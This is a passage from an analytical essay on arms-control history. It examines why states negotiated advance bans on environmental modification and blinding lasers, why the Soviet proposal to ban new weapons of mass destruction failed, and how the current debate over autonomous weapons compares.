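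In September 1974 the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Group* listed hypothetical attacks to raise with the Soviets, including steered typhoons and altered ocean currents. ACDA objected that going into such detail might "stimulate military interest where there is none today". Negotiators therefore had a reason to leave the threat vague, since better evidence about it might have helped to create it.

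In August 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union tabled identical drafts that used the American threshold and dropped the ordinary methods of destruction from the Soviet list. That year the Soviet Union was also promoting a separate ban on unspecified new weapons of mass destruction.

### Acting before the techniques worked

Supporters of the convention in Geneva argued for it as a precaution, without claiming that environmental warfare was imminent. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976), the American delegation accepted that some techniques on its list were only theoretically possible and said it was important to rule them out before anyone perfected them. The Soviet delegation said that techniques then inconceivable might develop rapidly. Romania did not consider the matter urgent but thought a ban could keep the arms race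 from spreading to a new field.

The Polish delegate, Wyzner, had put the case most strongly in March 1975, when he urged states to prevent "the slightest chance" of the deliberate destruction of the environment. Taken literally, this would justify a ban on any mechanism a delegate could imagine, however unlikely. It would also rule out exceptions, since small-scale uses are the most likely. But in 1976 Poland gave unqualified support to the American and Soviet drafts, including their threshold.

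West Germany proposed a stricter standard, under which the list would include only techniques that serious scientific opinion considered possible in the foreseeable future. It suggested adding the diversion of rivers, which engineers already knew how to do. Its delegation said that tsunamis, earthquakes, and changes to ocean currents and the ozone layer were not feasible weapons. The Soviet delegation disputed this and wanted experts to consider the question. Sweden also asked for a more realistic list, fearing that exotic examples would distract from serious developments elsewhere.

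The negotiators moved the exotic examples from the treaty to the Understandings, the agreed notes on its meaning. West Germany's test would have required someone to judge which mechanisms were credible. The sponsors avoided that by treating the examples as illustrations, so governments that disagreed about whether anyone could cause a tsunami could still sign the same text.

Some delegations wanted the ban to cover more than the use of the weapons. The Netherlands proposed a ban on preparing to use them, which would in effect have covered military research. The United States called this unrealistic, and Canada pointed out that the same research serves peaceful and military purposes. The final text prohibits only hostile use, so both governments could continue to study the techniques.

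### "Widespread, long-lasting or severe"

The hardest dispute was over the threshold for a violation. The 1974 summit statement referred to "widespread, long-lasting, and severe" effects, but the drafts of 1975 said "or", so an attack would break the treaty if it met any one of the three conditions. In January 1976 Thomas Davies, an assistant director of ACDA, told a Senate committee that "long-lasting" might mean perhaps a week, which would have covered many small operations. By April the American delegation in Geneva was saying that it meant several months, or about a season.

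The committee adopted the longer period and defined "widespread" as several hundred square kilometres. It defined "severe" effects as those that seriously disrupted or harmed people's lives, the economy, natural resources or other assets. The numbers made the treaty clearer, but no delegation had calculated them from an estimate of harm.

Mexico led the opposition to the threshold. It rewrote Article I as a permission, under which each party "shall be entitled" to use environmental techniques as weapons if the effects stayed below the threshold. This overstated the law, because a treaty does not authorise everything it fails to prohibit, and the ordinary laws of war still applied. Mexico also argued that states were making law on a completely new subject and that a partial ban would set a precedent. Argentina, Pakistan, Yugoslavia and others also wanted to remove the threshold. Romania complained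 that the drafts reflected the views of states with advanced technology and large territories. An area of several hundred square kilometres is a small part of the Soviet Union but could include all of Grenada, which covers less than 350.

The American delegation replied that without a threshold, states would quarrel over trivial incidents and make accusations nobody could prove. India agreed. Argentina answered that the biological weapons treaty had no threshold and that its parties could settle minor complaints by consultation. The Dutch thought a total ban would be better and that a good complaints procedure would handle trivial cases. Once the definitions were in place, however, the Dutch delegate van der Zee looked for hostile acts the convention would still allow and found little more than making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

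Van der Zee had a point. The American delegation had said that "widespread" could cover the combined result of operations over months or years. If seeding had really lengthened the monsoon over a large area and caused serious flooding, a similar campaign against another party might break the convention. The Pentagon had kept the right to small-scale rainmaking, which was the least useful kind and the hardest to detect.

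### The votes

When the draft convention reached the General Assembly in autumn 1976, Mexico introduced a rival resolution on behalf of twelve states. Mexico argued that partial bans encourage governments to develop new weapons below the threshold, citing nuclear tests, which had multiplied after the partial test ban of 1963. On 10 December the Assembly approved the convention by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. Albania, Ecuador, Grenada, Kenya, Kuwait, Mexico, Panama and Zambia voted against it.

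Opponents in Geneva wanted a broader ban or, like Mexico and Nigeria, thought the committee should spend its time on nuclear tests and chemical weapons. Most did not complain that the evidence was weak. The US Senate approved the treaty in November 1979 by 98 votes to none, and President Carter ratified it two weeks later.

### A weak case or an empty promise?

The case for ENMOD had the weakest evidence of the four on every question. Nobody had demonstrated the worst mechanisms, estimated how many people they would kill, or said how likely a state was to use them. There was no agreement even on the effect of rainmaking, which the Americans had practised for years. Jozef Goldblat, a Polish diplomat and writer on arms control, observed in 1982 that no rational government was likely to cause most of the listed disasters on purpose, because it could not confine them to its enemy.

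These doubts reduced both the expected harm and the value of the weapons. Since a government had almost nothing to give up, only a very small probability of harm was needed to make the ban worthwhile. The American documents support this explanation better than the idea that officials found the threat convincing. Officials could not say how most of the banned weapons would work, and they kept the one technique they had. At the August meeting, Kissinger remarked that in a major war the United States would have to reassess its position.

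Still, by signing, the United States gave up a small chance of a useful weapon in return for protection against a small chance of an attack, and it had no numerical estimate of either chance. The Joint Chiefs worried that a technological breakthrough would make a useless option valuable, and according to the Pentagon's own study, the ionosphere might matter. If such a breakthrough came, the treaty would bar the United States from using the result against another party above the threshold.

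### Does the convention reach further?

Some recent legal work argues that ENMOD, which commentators have often treated as a relic about science fiction, covers much simpler methods, and that states therefore gave up more in 1976 than critics suppose. Article II defines environmental modification as "any technique" for changing the earth through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes, and does not require the technique to be new. The American delegate, Joseph Martin, told the committee that the disasters listed in the Understandings were examples, and that causing them would always break the treaty, so the list does not mark its outer limit. He contrasted deliberate changes to the environment with the incidental damage that bombs and vehicles do. On this reading, an army that burns a forest or breaches a dam to transform the landscape may violate the convention if the effects are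 large enough.

The best evidence for the broader reading is that the treaty can cover herbicides, which needed no scientific breakthrough. When Britain asked about them in 1976, the United States said the ban would cover them if their effects met the threshold, and the parties confirmed this at a 1992 review conference. The legal scholar Cymie Payne wrote in 2020 that the decision suggested a shift towards a wider prohibition. Lawyers have since applied the argument to the destruction of the Kakhovka dam in Ukraine, which affected some 7,300 square kilometres. Russia and Ukraine are both parties, so Russia may have broken the treaty if it breached the dam deliberately.

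The drafting history supports this argument less than the text does. The preamble refers to "new means of warfare", and the interagency report of 1974 treated herbicides as a separate arms control problem. The American concession to Britain also gave up little, because President Ford had renounced the first use of herbicides in war a year earlier, except to clear vegetation in and around American bases. At the 1992 conference some states still maintained that the convention covered only future technologies, with herbicides as an exception. The broader reading may be legally correct, but it is weak evidence of what the American government thought it was giving up.

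The parties have not met to settle the question. In 2013 the UN Secretary-General asked whether they wanted a third review conference, which needed the support of ten states. According to the ICRC, fewer than ten said yes.

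## What persuaded states to ban blinding lasers?

Doctors had seen laser burns of the retina since the 1960s, so there was little doubt that a blinding laser would work. In the environmental warfare talks, by contrast, nobody could explain how to start an earthquake on purpose. Governments doubted that armies would ever build blinding lasers in large numbers, and most of them ignored the subject for years after Sweden and Switzerland asked them to act in 1986.

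### How a laser blinds

A laser beam with a wavelength between about 400 and 1,400 nanometres, which covers visible light and the nearest part of the infrared, passes through the front of the eye, and the lens focuses it on a tiny spot on the retina. Focusing makes the light about 100,000 times more intense, so a beam too weak to harm the skin can burn the retina or burst its blood vessels in less time than it takes to blink. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more light. *Blinded by the Light* (McCall 1997) explains that victims usually lose only the centre of their vision. They may not need a guide, but they will struggle to read, drive or aim a rifle, and no treatment can restore the lost sight.

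Armies learned much about laser eye injuries from accidents, because they had used lasers since the 1960s to measure the distance to targets. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) describes a 19-year-old German who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from 25 metres away when he saw a red flash and immediately lost some of the sight in both eyes. The report also cites a study of 180 accidental laser eye injuries in the United States between 1964 and 1994, whose victims included technicians, scientists and pilots. More than 90 per cent of them lost some visual function, and in 77 per cent of those cases the loss was permanent. Supporters of a laser ban could therefore cite actual injuries, evidence that was missing when Captain Mahan refused to ban gas shells in 1899 because nobody had properly tested one.

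### Four meetings of experts

According to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995), Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973. Government experts discussed laser weapons at conferences in Lucerne and Lugano soon afterwards, but some thought nobody was likely to develop such weapons in the near future.

Sweden and Switzerland drafted a resolution for the 1986 International Conference of the Red Cross suggesting that blinding soldiers with lasers might already be illegal. Doswald-Beck recalls that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected, and that the others discussed the matter little because they had hardly heard of such weapons. Delegates knew about lasers in space from President Reagan's missile defence programme, but not about lasers for use against infantry. The conference merely appealed to governments to take care that their new weapons were lawful.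 Sweden then tried the United Nations General Assembly in 1986 and 1987, and met the same indifference.

Staff at the ICRC searched military journals for signs that armies were developing blinding lasers. They found enough articles to justify a meeting of experts, which became a series of four.

Laser engineers, military officers, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers attended the first meeting, in June 1989. The ICRC asked them whether anyone was likely to manufacture blinding lasers on any scale, whether the weapons would blind most of the people they hit, and whether the law already prohibited them. The experts thought the problem serious enough to study in more depth.

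A smaller group of specialists in lasers and eye injuries met in May 1990. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) reports two technical points that emerged from the meetings and later discussions. First, a laser that can destroy an electronic sensor has much the same energy and wavelength as one that can damage an eye, so an army could describe almost any blinding weapon as a device for attacking equipment. Second, nobody could build a laser guaranteed only to dazzle, because a beam that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

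Medical experts also estimated in 1990 that between 25 and 50 per cent of soldiers without eye protection would suffer laser damage that impaired their sight, enough to overwhelm any field hospital. Like the World Health Organization's anthrax figures, this estimate covered only the consequences of an attack, not its likelihood. Goggles offered little protection because they block only the wavelengths they are designed for, and a laser can emit several at once.

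In November 1990, military doctors, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds. The last meeting, in April 1991, dealt with the law and what governments should do. Most of the 37 officials there, who came from 22 countries, favoured a treaty, but they attended in a personal capacity, so their opinions did not commit their governments.

### Is it better to be blind than dead?

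The ICRC had called the November meeting because opponents of a ban argued that blinding a soldier was better than killing him, and no worse than other things that happen in battle. American army lawyers concluded in 1988 that a laser would not cause unnecessary suffering even if it blinded an enemy permanently, and called the injury "more humane" than those from comparable weapons. They pointed out that many wounds outlast a war and that no rule requires armies to design weapons that avoid this. An army review in 1994 added that any soldier within range of a laser would also be within range of weapons that could lawfully kill him.

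This argument compares blindness with death, but for most casualties the alternative to blindness was a wound that would heal. Peters puts the share of casualties killed by rifles and other conventional weapons at about a quarter. Around 60 per cent of casualties recover fully, and half of the wounded return to duty within fifty days.

Opponents of the weapon also denied that it would replace bullets. The ICRC's *Blinding laser weapons*, a set of answers to sceptics, points out that an attacker could not tell from a distance whether the beam had blinded anyone, and so would shoot as well. A newly blinded soldier would also be easier to hit. Colonel Sam Gardiner, a Pentagon consultant, had similarly described the theory of using non-lethal weapons in the 1991 Gulf War as stopping the enemy and then destroying them with conventional weapons. But the ICRC was predicting how armies would use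 a weapon for which they had not yet written tactics. As late as July 1995, the US Army acknowledged that it had no specific doctrine for using lasers.

Better casualty statistics could not have settled whether blindness was worse than a one-in-four chance of death. At the ICRC's meetings, one expert cited the large sums that insurers pay for lost sight, and a military psychiatrist said soldiers dreaded eye injuries more than any others. This evidence of what people value was relevant to a rule against unnecessary suffering. Robin Coupland, an ICRC surgeon who later proposed medical criteria for applying the rule, conceded that states had banned exploding bullets and poison gas because they found them horrific, without any objective analysis.

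### Why governments waited

In 1991 the ICRC drafted another resolution, which condemned blinding as a method of warfare, for a conference due that autumn. The conference did not meet until 1995. When the ICRC sounded out governments in the meantime, a few were unwilling to accept such a resolution and many others did not care. Some also disliked adding to the law of war as a matter of principle.

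The experts had spent two years strengthening the evidence that lasers destroy retinas, which indifferent governments didn't dispute. A foreign ministry could accept that evidence and still see no reason to negotiate if no army was about to use the weapons. Governments kept their laser programmes secret, so the ICRC relied on the specialist press for evidence that armies might use them. That coverage became less alarming after 1991. Articles still described new laser weapons but tended to mention only their dazzling effects, although Doswald-Beck notes that the same devices could blind the naked eye at several hundred metres or more.

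The opportunity to negotiate a ban came from a review conference of the CCW, which France requested in 1993 and governments wanted to use to tighten the rules on landmines. Possible new protocols got onto the agenda only because Sweden kept pressing for them, and the request to the UN Secretary-General did not mention lasers. Yet when the preparatory meetings discussed lasers in August 1994, twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke approved of a ban on blinding with them.

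The ICRC then took the campaign beyond diplomats. It published a short brochure that compared laser victims with the soldiers gassed in 1918, and Red Cross societies lobbied politicians in their own countries. The World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and several veterans' organisations joined the campaign. In January 1995 the American delegate Michael Matheson defended his government's opposition to a protocol, saying that the difficulties it would cause for the legitimate use of lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". In February President Clinton wrote to three members of Congress that negotiations on lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing because the three were leading the campaign against mines.

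### The weapon goes on sale

In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco displayed a 33-kilogram, tripod-mounted laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed among the main uses "to injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, especially those aiming through an optical instrument. According to Norinco, the laser could injure an eye two to three kilometres away, or up to five if the victim was looking through a magnifying sight. These were sales claims, but Norinco was advertising blinding as a selling point, whereas other developers said their lasers were for attacking equipment. McCall considers the ZM-87 possibly the greatest single impetus to the ban.

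The American army was meanwhile preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System, which soldiers would fire from an M-16 rifle. The device weighed 42 pounds and, according to the army's own documents, could burn out a retina 3,000 feet away. Officially it was for finding and disrupting enemy optical equipment. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of this and nine other American laser programmes, several of them previously unknown to the public. It had obtained one of the army's legal reviews under the Freedom of Information Act.

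Doswald-Beck writes that these developments seemed discouraging but helped the campaign, because officials in many governments had still believed that the weapons were far in the future. The evidence did not include an estimate of how likely lasers were to spread, but governments that had asked for proof of urgency could now see that the American version would cost between $85,000 and $100,000 each. The ICRC had also argued that small arms are easy to copy and smuggle, which gave countries without laser programmes a reason to care about other countries' programmes.

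Defense Secretary William Perry reviewed American policy over the summer, while members of Congress urged him to prohibit deliberate blinding. He found little support for blinding among senior officers. His deputy under secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said that many people were uncomfortable with blinding, whatever the law, and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements". By some estimates the Pentagon had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons over two decades without fully fielding one.

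Blinding lasers had practical drawbacks as weapons. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and smoke and dust weaken the beam. The gunner cannot easily tell whether he has hit anything or by how much he has missed, and long-range guided weapons could already do most of what lasers were meant to do. Commanders were also uneasy about using them. When the army and marines sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni prohibited his troops from using them to dazzle people.

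American troops would also be at risk if the weapons spread. In 1987 the defense secretary condemned possible Soviet work on blinding lasers, and one official told reporters that the effect on morale would be "horrendous". The Marine Corps worried that enemies with adjustable lasers could prevent its men from using binoculars or even looking towards the enemy. It responded by requesting a laser of its own, but the same fear was also a good argument for a ban.

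The Pentagon signed a $16.8 million contract for the rifle-mounted system on 31 August 1995, and announced its new policy against blinding the next day. Human Rights Watch reasonably suspected that officials had worded the policy to protect every existing programme, since the phrase "unenhanced vision" excluded soldiers using binoculars. But on 5 October the deputy defense secretary cancelled the most important one, the rifle-mounted system, even though officials could have argued that the new policy allowed it. The army had hoped to buy about 2,500 of the systems.

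### Had lasers already blinded soldiers?

Doswald-Beck describes the protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not yet appeared on the battlefield. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now cite the protocol as a precedent, so it matters whether that description is true.

The main evidence that lasers had already been used to injure soldiers comes from the war between Iran and Iraq in the 1980s. FAS's *Anti-Personnel Lasers* states that Iraqi lasers caused more than 4,000 documented eye casualties among Iranian soldiers, which it says suggests that Iraq used some lasers specifically to injure people. *Blinding weapons*, a page on a laser safety website, traces most of that account to an American medical intelligence report of August 1990, but that report does not contain the figure. The figure apparently comes from a CIA document of June 1997, nearly two years after the Vienna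 conference. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org told the website that the document was authentic but its origin was hard to establish.

The negotiators therefore had much weaker evidence. In September 1995 Human Rights Watch quoted American medical intelligence as saying that laser eye injuries in the war were "highly probable". The intelligence analysts thought the most likely cause was the range-finders on Iraqi tanks, which crews may have aimed at people on purpose, but they could not confirm that Iraq had fielded lasers as weapons. *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), written by a journalist at the conference, called the reports of laser injuries unsubstantiated.

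Evidence from other conflicts is equally uncertain. Soviet troops may have aimed range-finders at Chinese soldiers in the 1970s, and Laser Wars' *That Time the Soviet Union Allegedly Used Lasers to Blind Mujahideen Fighters* recounts similar allegations from Afghanistan. The Naval Research Advisory Committee's *Laser Eye Protection* (1988) noted that some Soviet lasers seemed too powerful for range-finding, but the American panel did not know whether they were meant for use against people. Britain put a laser on its warships to dazzle Argentine pilots in the 1982 Falklands War. A spokesman later said there was no evidence the navy had used it, but a minister then admitted that it had. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier measuring the distance to an Iraqi bunker saw a red flash from it and lost the vision in his left eye.

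Lasers had very probably injured soldiers before 1995, and some of the operators may have intended this. Peters claims only that states banned the weapon before its large-scale deployment, which fits the evidence better than Doswald-Beck's version. The protocol still counts as an advance ban, because its main prohibition covers lasers designed to blind, and no army is known to have used those widely. The earlier injuries would have been awkward evidence for the campaign, since most had apparently been caused by range-finders, which every army wanted to keep.

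### What the text conceded

The draft that reached the Vienna conference prohibited using laser beams from any source to blind people "as a method of warfare". Britain and the United States feared that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a range-finder might be charged with a war crime. The British said they would have to restrict their range-finders, making other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that delegates should worry about the victims, not possible defendants. The draft already exempted accidents, and lawyers were used to proving intent, but Britain and the United States did not give way. Article 2 of the final text instead requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, including training their forces.

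Article 1 uses the Pentagon's phrase "specifically designed", and delegations disagreed about what it meant. France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The Americans said that a weapon would be illegal even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded the conference to write this into the article. The final article was stricter than the Pentagon's announcement, but it protected only the naked eye and eyes behind glasses or contact lenses.

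Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate uses of lasers, "including laser systems used against optical equipment". Delegates added the phrase about optical equipment in the private consultation of 3 October, apparently so that certain states would accept Article 2. A laser can destroy a camera, but it passes through binoculars without damaging them and burns the user's eyes. Doswald-Beck argues that the exemption cannot cover this injury because it is direct and deliberate. Arkin reads the text as prohibiting only lasers for use against the naked eye. Doswald-Beck's reading fits the word "incidental" better, but a government that wanted to attack soldiers who were using binoculars could cite Arkin's.

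Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four opposed this because it would require verification measures that the conference had no time to negotiate, and the chairman agreed that inspections would have to be intrusive. But Austria secured a ban on transfers, arguing that a party could otherwise supply the weapon to a state outside the treaty. Peters notes that no earlier agreement had outlawed both the use and the transfer of a conventional weapon.

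Delegates wanted a numerical definition of blindness, and the only internationally recognised measure was the Snellen scale, which opticians use to test how sharply people see. Someone with 20/200 vision must stand 20 feet from an object to see what a person with normal sight sees at 200. John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that the scale measures blur, so it suits diseases such as cataracts but doesn't account for the field of vision lost when a laser destroys patches of the retina. He recommended defining blindness by what the victim could no longer do.

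Some delegations insisted on a numerical threshold for blindness, against the advice of specialists at the conference, so that they could establish whether someone had broken the rule. One said its weapons designers needed a number too. The United States proposed 20/400, which would have counted fewer victims as blind. Article 4 describes blindness as irreversible and seriously disabling loss of vision, and also gives the figure 20/200. The number made the rule look precise, much as "several hundred square kilometres" had done for ENMOD.

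### Compliance since 1995

China's delegate welcomed the protocol, and Norinco seems to have taken the ZM-87 off the market. But in November 1995, American army lawyers claimed in a preliminary analysis that states had meant to prohibit only the mass blinding of soldiers, not the blinding of individuals. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative Lane Evans protested to Perry, who rejected this interpretation in May 1996. He also said the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it was forbidden to use, although the protocol would have allowed it to develop them. The protocol entered into force in 1998.

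The most serious allegations since then come from eastern Ukraine. In July 2016 three Ukrainian border guards near the town of Maryinka suffered eye injuries while watching Russian-backed forces through binoculars and monoculars. In October 2018 another guard saw a yellow flash through his binoculars, and doctors diagnosed a laser injury that had reduced the function of his right eye by 80 per cent. *Blinding weapons* reprints the Ukrainian border service's count of seven such cases since 2014, with almost full recovery in at least five.

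Ukrainian officers suspected that Russia was testing a new weapon, but nobody independently identified the devices. Even if someone had, gaps in the 1995 ban would make prosecution difficult, because the men were looking through optical instruments, most of them regained their sight, and an ordinary range-finder might have caused the same burns. Lasers that were not designed to blind are also dangerous, and during the Iraq war American soldiers injured one another with non-lethal lasers, costing one man the sight of an eye.

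More recent complaints have mostly concerned dazzling, which the protocol does not prohibit unless it causes permanent blindness. In February 2023 the Philippines said that a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded sailors on the bridge of a Philippine vessel with a green laser. China replied that its crew had been measuring the other ship's distance and speed. In November 2025 Britain accused a Russian ship, the *Yantar*, of directing lasers at the pilots of aircraft tracking it.

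## When did the same kind of argument fail?

Supporters of the laser protocol persuaded governments to ban a weapon that armies had hardly used. Two other campaigns for an advance ban have not produced a treaty. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against new weapons of mass destruction, including any that scientists might invent later, but got only non-binding resolutions. Since 2013 governments have met under the CCW, the convention that produced the laser protocol, to discuss weapons that choose their own targets, but in November 2026 they again failed to start negotiating a treaty.

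### A treaty with a gap in Article I

On 23 September 1975 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked the General Assembly to take up the subject urgently. In his letter, which the United Nations' *Request for the Inclusion of an Additional Item in the Agenda* (1975) reproduces, he claimed that states could now create weapons of mass destruction "even more dangerous than nuclear weapons", but he did not name one.

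Gromyko attached a draft treaty in which each party would promise not to develop or manufacture new types of weapons of mass destruction, or new systems of such weapons. Where Article I should have described them, the draft had only the bracketed note "to be specified through negotiations on the subject". If science later opened up areas not on the agreed list, the parties would negotiate to extend the ban. As under the biological weapons treaty, a state that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

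The United Nations (1975) printed the draft as an annex to a resolution of 11 December, in which the General Assembly asked the CCD to work out a treaty with the help of experts.

The argument for acting early was reasonable. According to the United Nations report on the committee's 1976 session, the Soviet delegation said that removing weapons from arsenals was harder than prohibiting ones that did not exist or were still experimental. A Hungarian speaker added that if one country developed such weapons, others would have to do the same. Western governments did not reject the principle. Britain supported it, and Canada agreed in 1977, according to United Nations records, that states should if possible prohibit new weapons of mass destruction before anyone developed them.

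### Moscow's examples

The US State Department's *Telegram 2926 From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* describes three informal meetings the committee held on the proposal on 7 and 8 April 1976. The main Soviet expert, the academician Fokin, warned that a list of known ideas could leave out more threatening weapons that might emerge later. But the other delegations wanted examples, so he began with laser fusion and with fission weapons made from elements heavier than uranium. He had taken both from talks at an open symposium in the United States in 1970.

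Professor Lohs, an East German toxicologist, said more specifically that contaminating a town with dioxin, a by-product of some herbicides, would make it permanently uninhabitable without damaging the buildings. Three months later an accident at a chemical plant near Seveso, in Italy, spread dioxin over nearby land and forced hundreds of people from their homes, so the mechanism was real. Lohs also described "ethnic weapons", which would exploit genetic differences to kill one group and spare others. Nobody had shown that human populations differ sharply enough for this to work. Fokin added drugs that affect the mind, very low-frequency sound, and radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

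The Soviet delegate, Roshchin, sorted the possible weapons by how much was known about them. Some used known scientific principles. Others had a scientific basis, but nobody had the technical means to build them. The rest would use entirely new principles "about which we currently know nothing". A plausibility argument has to name a mechanism that leads to harm, so it can't support a ban on weapons that nobody can describe.

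The American delegate, Joseph Martin, had given the Soviets four questions in advance:

1. Which weapons would Article I list?
2. Which new types did Soviet experts expect in the foreseeable future?
3. Which physical principles might produce one?
4. How would the parties agree that a "new area" of weapons development had emerged?

Roshchin complained that other countries were asking "negative questions" and said every committee member was obliged to add content to the proposal. He was trying to shift the burden of proof, since Moscow had asserted a danger and expected the doubters to help identify it. The American mission reported that most Western and non-aligned delegations still thought the proposal lacked "essential definition and substance".

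### Why an undefined weapon was hard to ban

Barton, the Canadian delegate, compared the proposal with the environmental warfare convention, which the committee was negotiating that year. He said that in both cases the parties needed to know exactly what they were banning. Schlaich, the West German delegate, thought the verification problem seemed insurmountable. Inspectors can look for a substance or device that someone has described, but a laboratory studying an unknown principle is hard to tell apart from any other.

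Several governments also worried about overlap with existing treaties. The United States and Britain held that the biological weapons treaty already covered genetic engineering. If a new treaty listed genetic weapons as a separate category, a state might argue that the older treaty had never covered them. Italy feared that a vague ban would obstruct useful research.

The Soviet Union tried to meet these objections. Eleven countries, including the United States and Britain, sent experts to a second round of meetings in August, where the Soviet delegation offered definitions. In September it proposed a broad definition in a memorandum to the General Assembly, which the US State Department's *Telegram 4005 From the Mission to the United Nations* summarises. The ban would cover weapons "based on qualitatively new principles of action", judged by how they worked, what they attacked or what effect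 they had. Examples included rays that affected the blood, sound that damaged internal organs, and genetic weapons that interfered with heredity. The memorandum also gave nuclear weapons carried by transport spaceships as an example of a new "system". The United States had unveiled its first space shuttle eleven days earlier, so American officials could see at least one American programme that the treaty might restrict.

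Sweden preferred the definition that a United Nations commission had adopted in 1948, which covered atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. Sweden concluded that the new treaty should leave out the types that other agreements or negotiations already dealt with and cover only future weapons of comparable destructiveness. This definition was clearer than the Soviet one, but nobody could apply it to a new weapon without knowing how destructive that weapon was.

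Britain argued that any potential weapon of mass destruction was either atomic, biological or chemical, or needed many more years of research before it became a real threat. It said the United Nations or the committee could consider scientific developments as they arose. Poland and Bulgaria objected that the point of a ban was to stop new weapons before anyone began designing them.

Both sides had reasonable arguments. Britain's approach relied on governments hearing about a new weapon in time, but military laboratories work in secret. The Soviet Union was itself hiding a large biological weapons programme, in breach of a treaty it had signed. That programme also weakens the Polish and Bulgarian case, because a ban agreed in advance had not stopped it.

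### What the United Nations adopted instead

In 1977 the Soviet Union revised its draft and added an annex of examples, including acoustic and electromagnetic radiation used against living things. That December the General Assembly passed two resolutions, neither legally binding. The Soviet Union favoured one, which asked the committee to continue negotiating a general treaty. The other, a Western initiative, urged states not to develop weapons of mass destruction based on new scientific principles and reaffirmed the 1948 definition. It also asked the committee to keep the subject under review and consider agreements on specific new weapons as they were identified. In 1978 the final document of the Assembly's first special session on disarmament, also not legally binding, referred to specific agreements on weapons "which may be identified".

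In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban on radiological weapons. Such weapons were easy to define, and neither country seemed to want them. But the talks stalled without producing a treaty, partly because Sweden and others wanted it to prohibit attacks on nuclear power stations as well.

The main problem with the general proposal was that nobody could define what it covered. Governments therefore could not agree on the harm or tell whether they were giving up something useful, so they could not judge the break-even probability. The 1972 missile defence treaty had also restricted technologies that did not yet exist, but only those that could replace interceptors, launchers or radars. Washington and Moscow therefore knew what kind of capability they were giving up, even if they didn't know what the technology would be. The Soviet proposal set no such limit. By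 the end of the 1976 session the United States had not formally rejected it but had called it "conceptually elusive".

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons present a different difficulty because some already exist. Once activated, they select and attack targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for an advance ban in 2012, and the CCW's parties agreed in November 2013 to discuss the subject. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017.

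Supporters of a ban argue that a soldier may recognise that a man carrying a rifle is trying to surrender, but software has to infer this from sensor data and may get it wrong. If a machine kills unlawfully, they add, courts may struggle to hold anyone responsible, because the commander may not have intended or foreseen the attack. They also warn that cheap autonomous weapons might spread to many countries and armed groups, and that fast ones might escalate a fight before anyone could intervene. Others object to letting a machine decide to kill a person at all, however accurate it is. Like the rule against unnecessary suffering, which helped the campaign against blinding lasers, this last objection doesn't depend on a probability.

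*Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, presented the laser protocol as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons. It said that both kinds of weapon offended the public conscience and threatened to spread, and that governments had banned blinding lasers without waiting for a large number of victims. Because that ban had left armies free to use lasers for other purposes, the report argued that states could likewise prohibit fully autonomous weapons without giving up useful robotics.

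### Speculative harm and accurate machines

Opponents reply that the worst harms are predictions. The law of war already requires an attacker to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon it uses. Many states must also review the legality of new weapons before fielding them. On this view, existing law already prohibits using a machine where it cannot meet these rules, and there is no need to ban one that can.

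Some opponents add that autonomy may save civilians. In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States argued that automated systems could identify targets more accurately, warn commanders that civilians were nearby and disarm munitions that missed. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot.

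The argument about accuracy is also speculative. Testing it would require knowing how often people and machines hit the wrong target under similar conditions, and armies do not publish those figures. A system that recognises tanks reliably in open desert may do much worse in a town, where the vehicles include buses and ambulances. Captain Mahan made a similar argument for gas shells in 1899.

The argument from existing law is more persuasive, but it doesn't rule out a treaty. In 1991, experts on blinding lasers disagreed about whether the weapons were already illegal, yet most wanted a specific protocol. A treaty can settle how general rules apply to a particular weapon. For autonomous weapons, it could specify how much control a commander must have over the target, area and duration of an attack.

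Battlefield evidence has not settled the dispute. In 2021 a United Nations panel on Libya reported that forces there had used drones able to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish whether the drones had killed anyone autonomously. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but have not spread widely. A drone wound does not show whether a person approved the strike, whereas an eye doctor can diagnose a laser burn.

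### Why blinding lasers are a poor model

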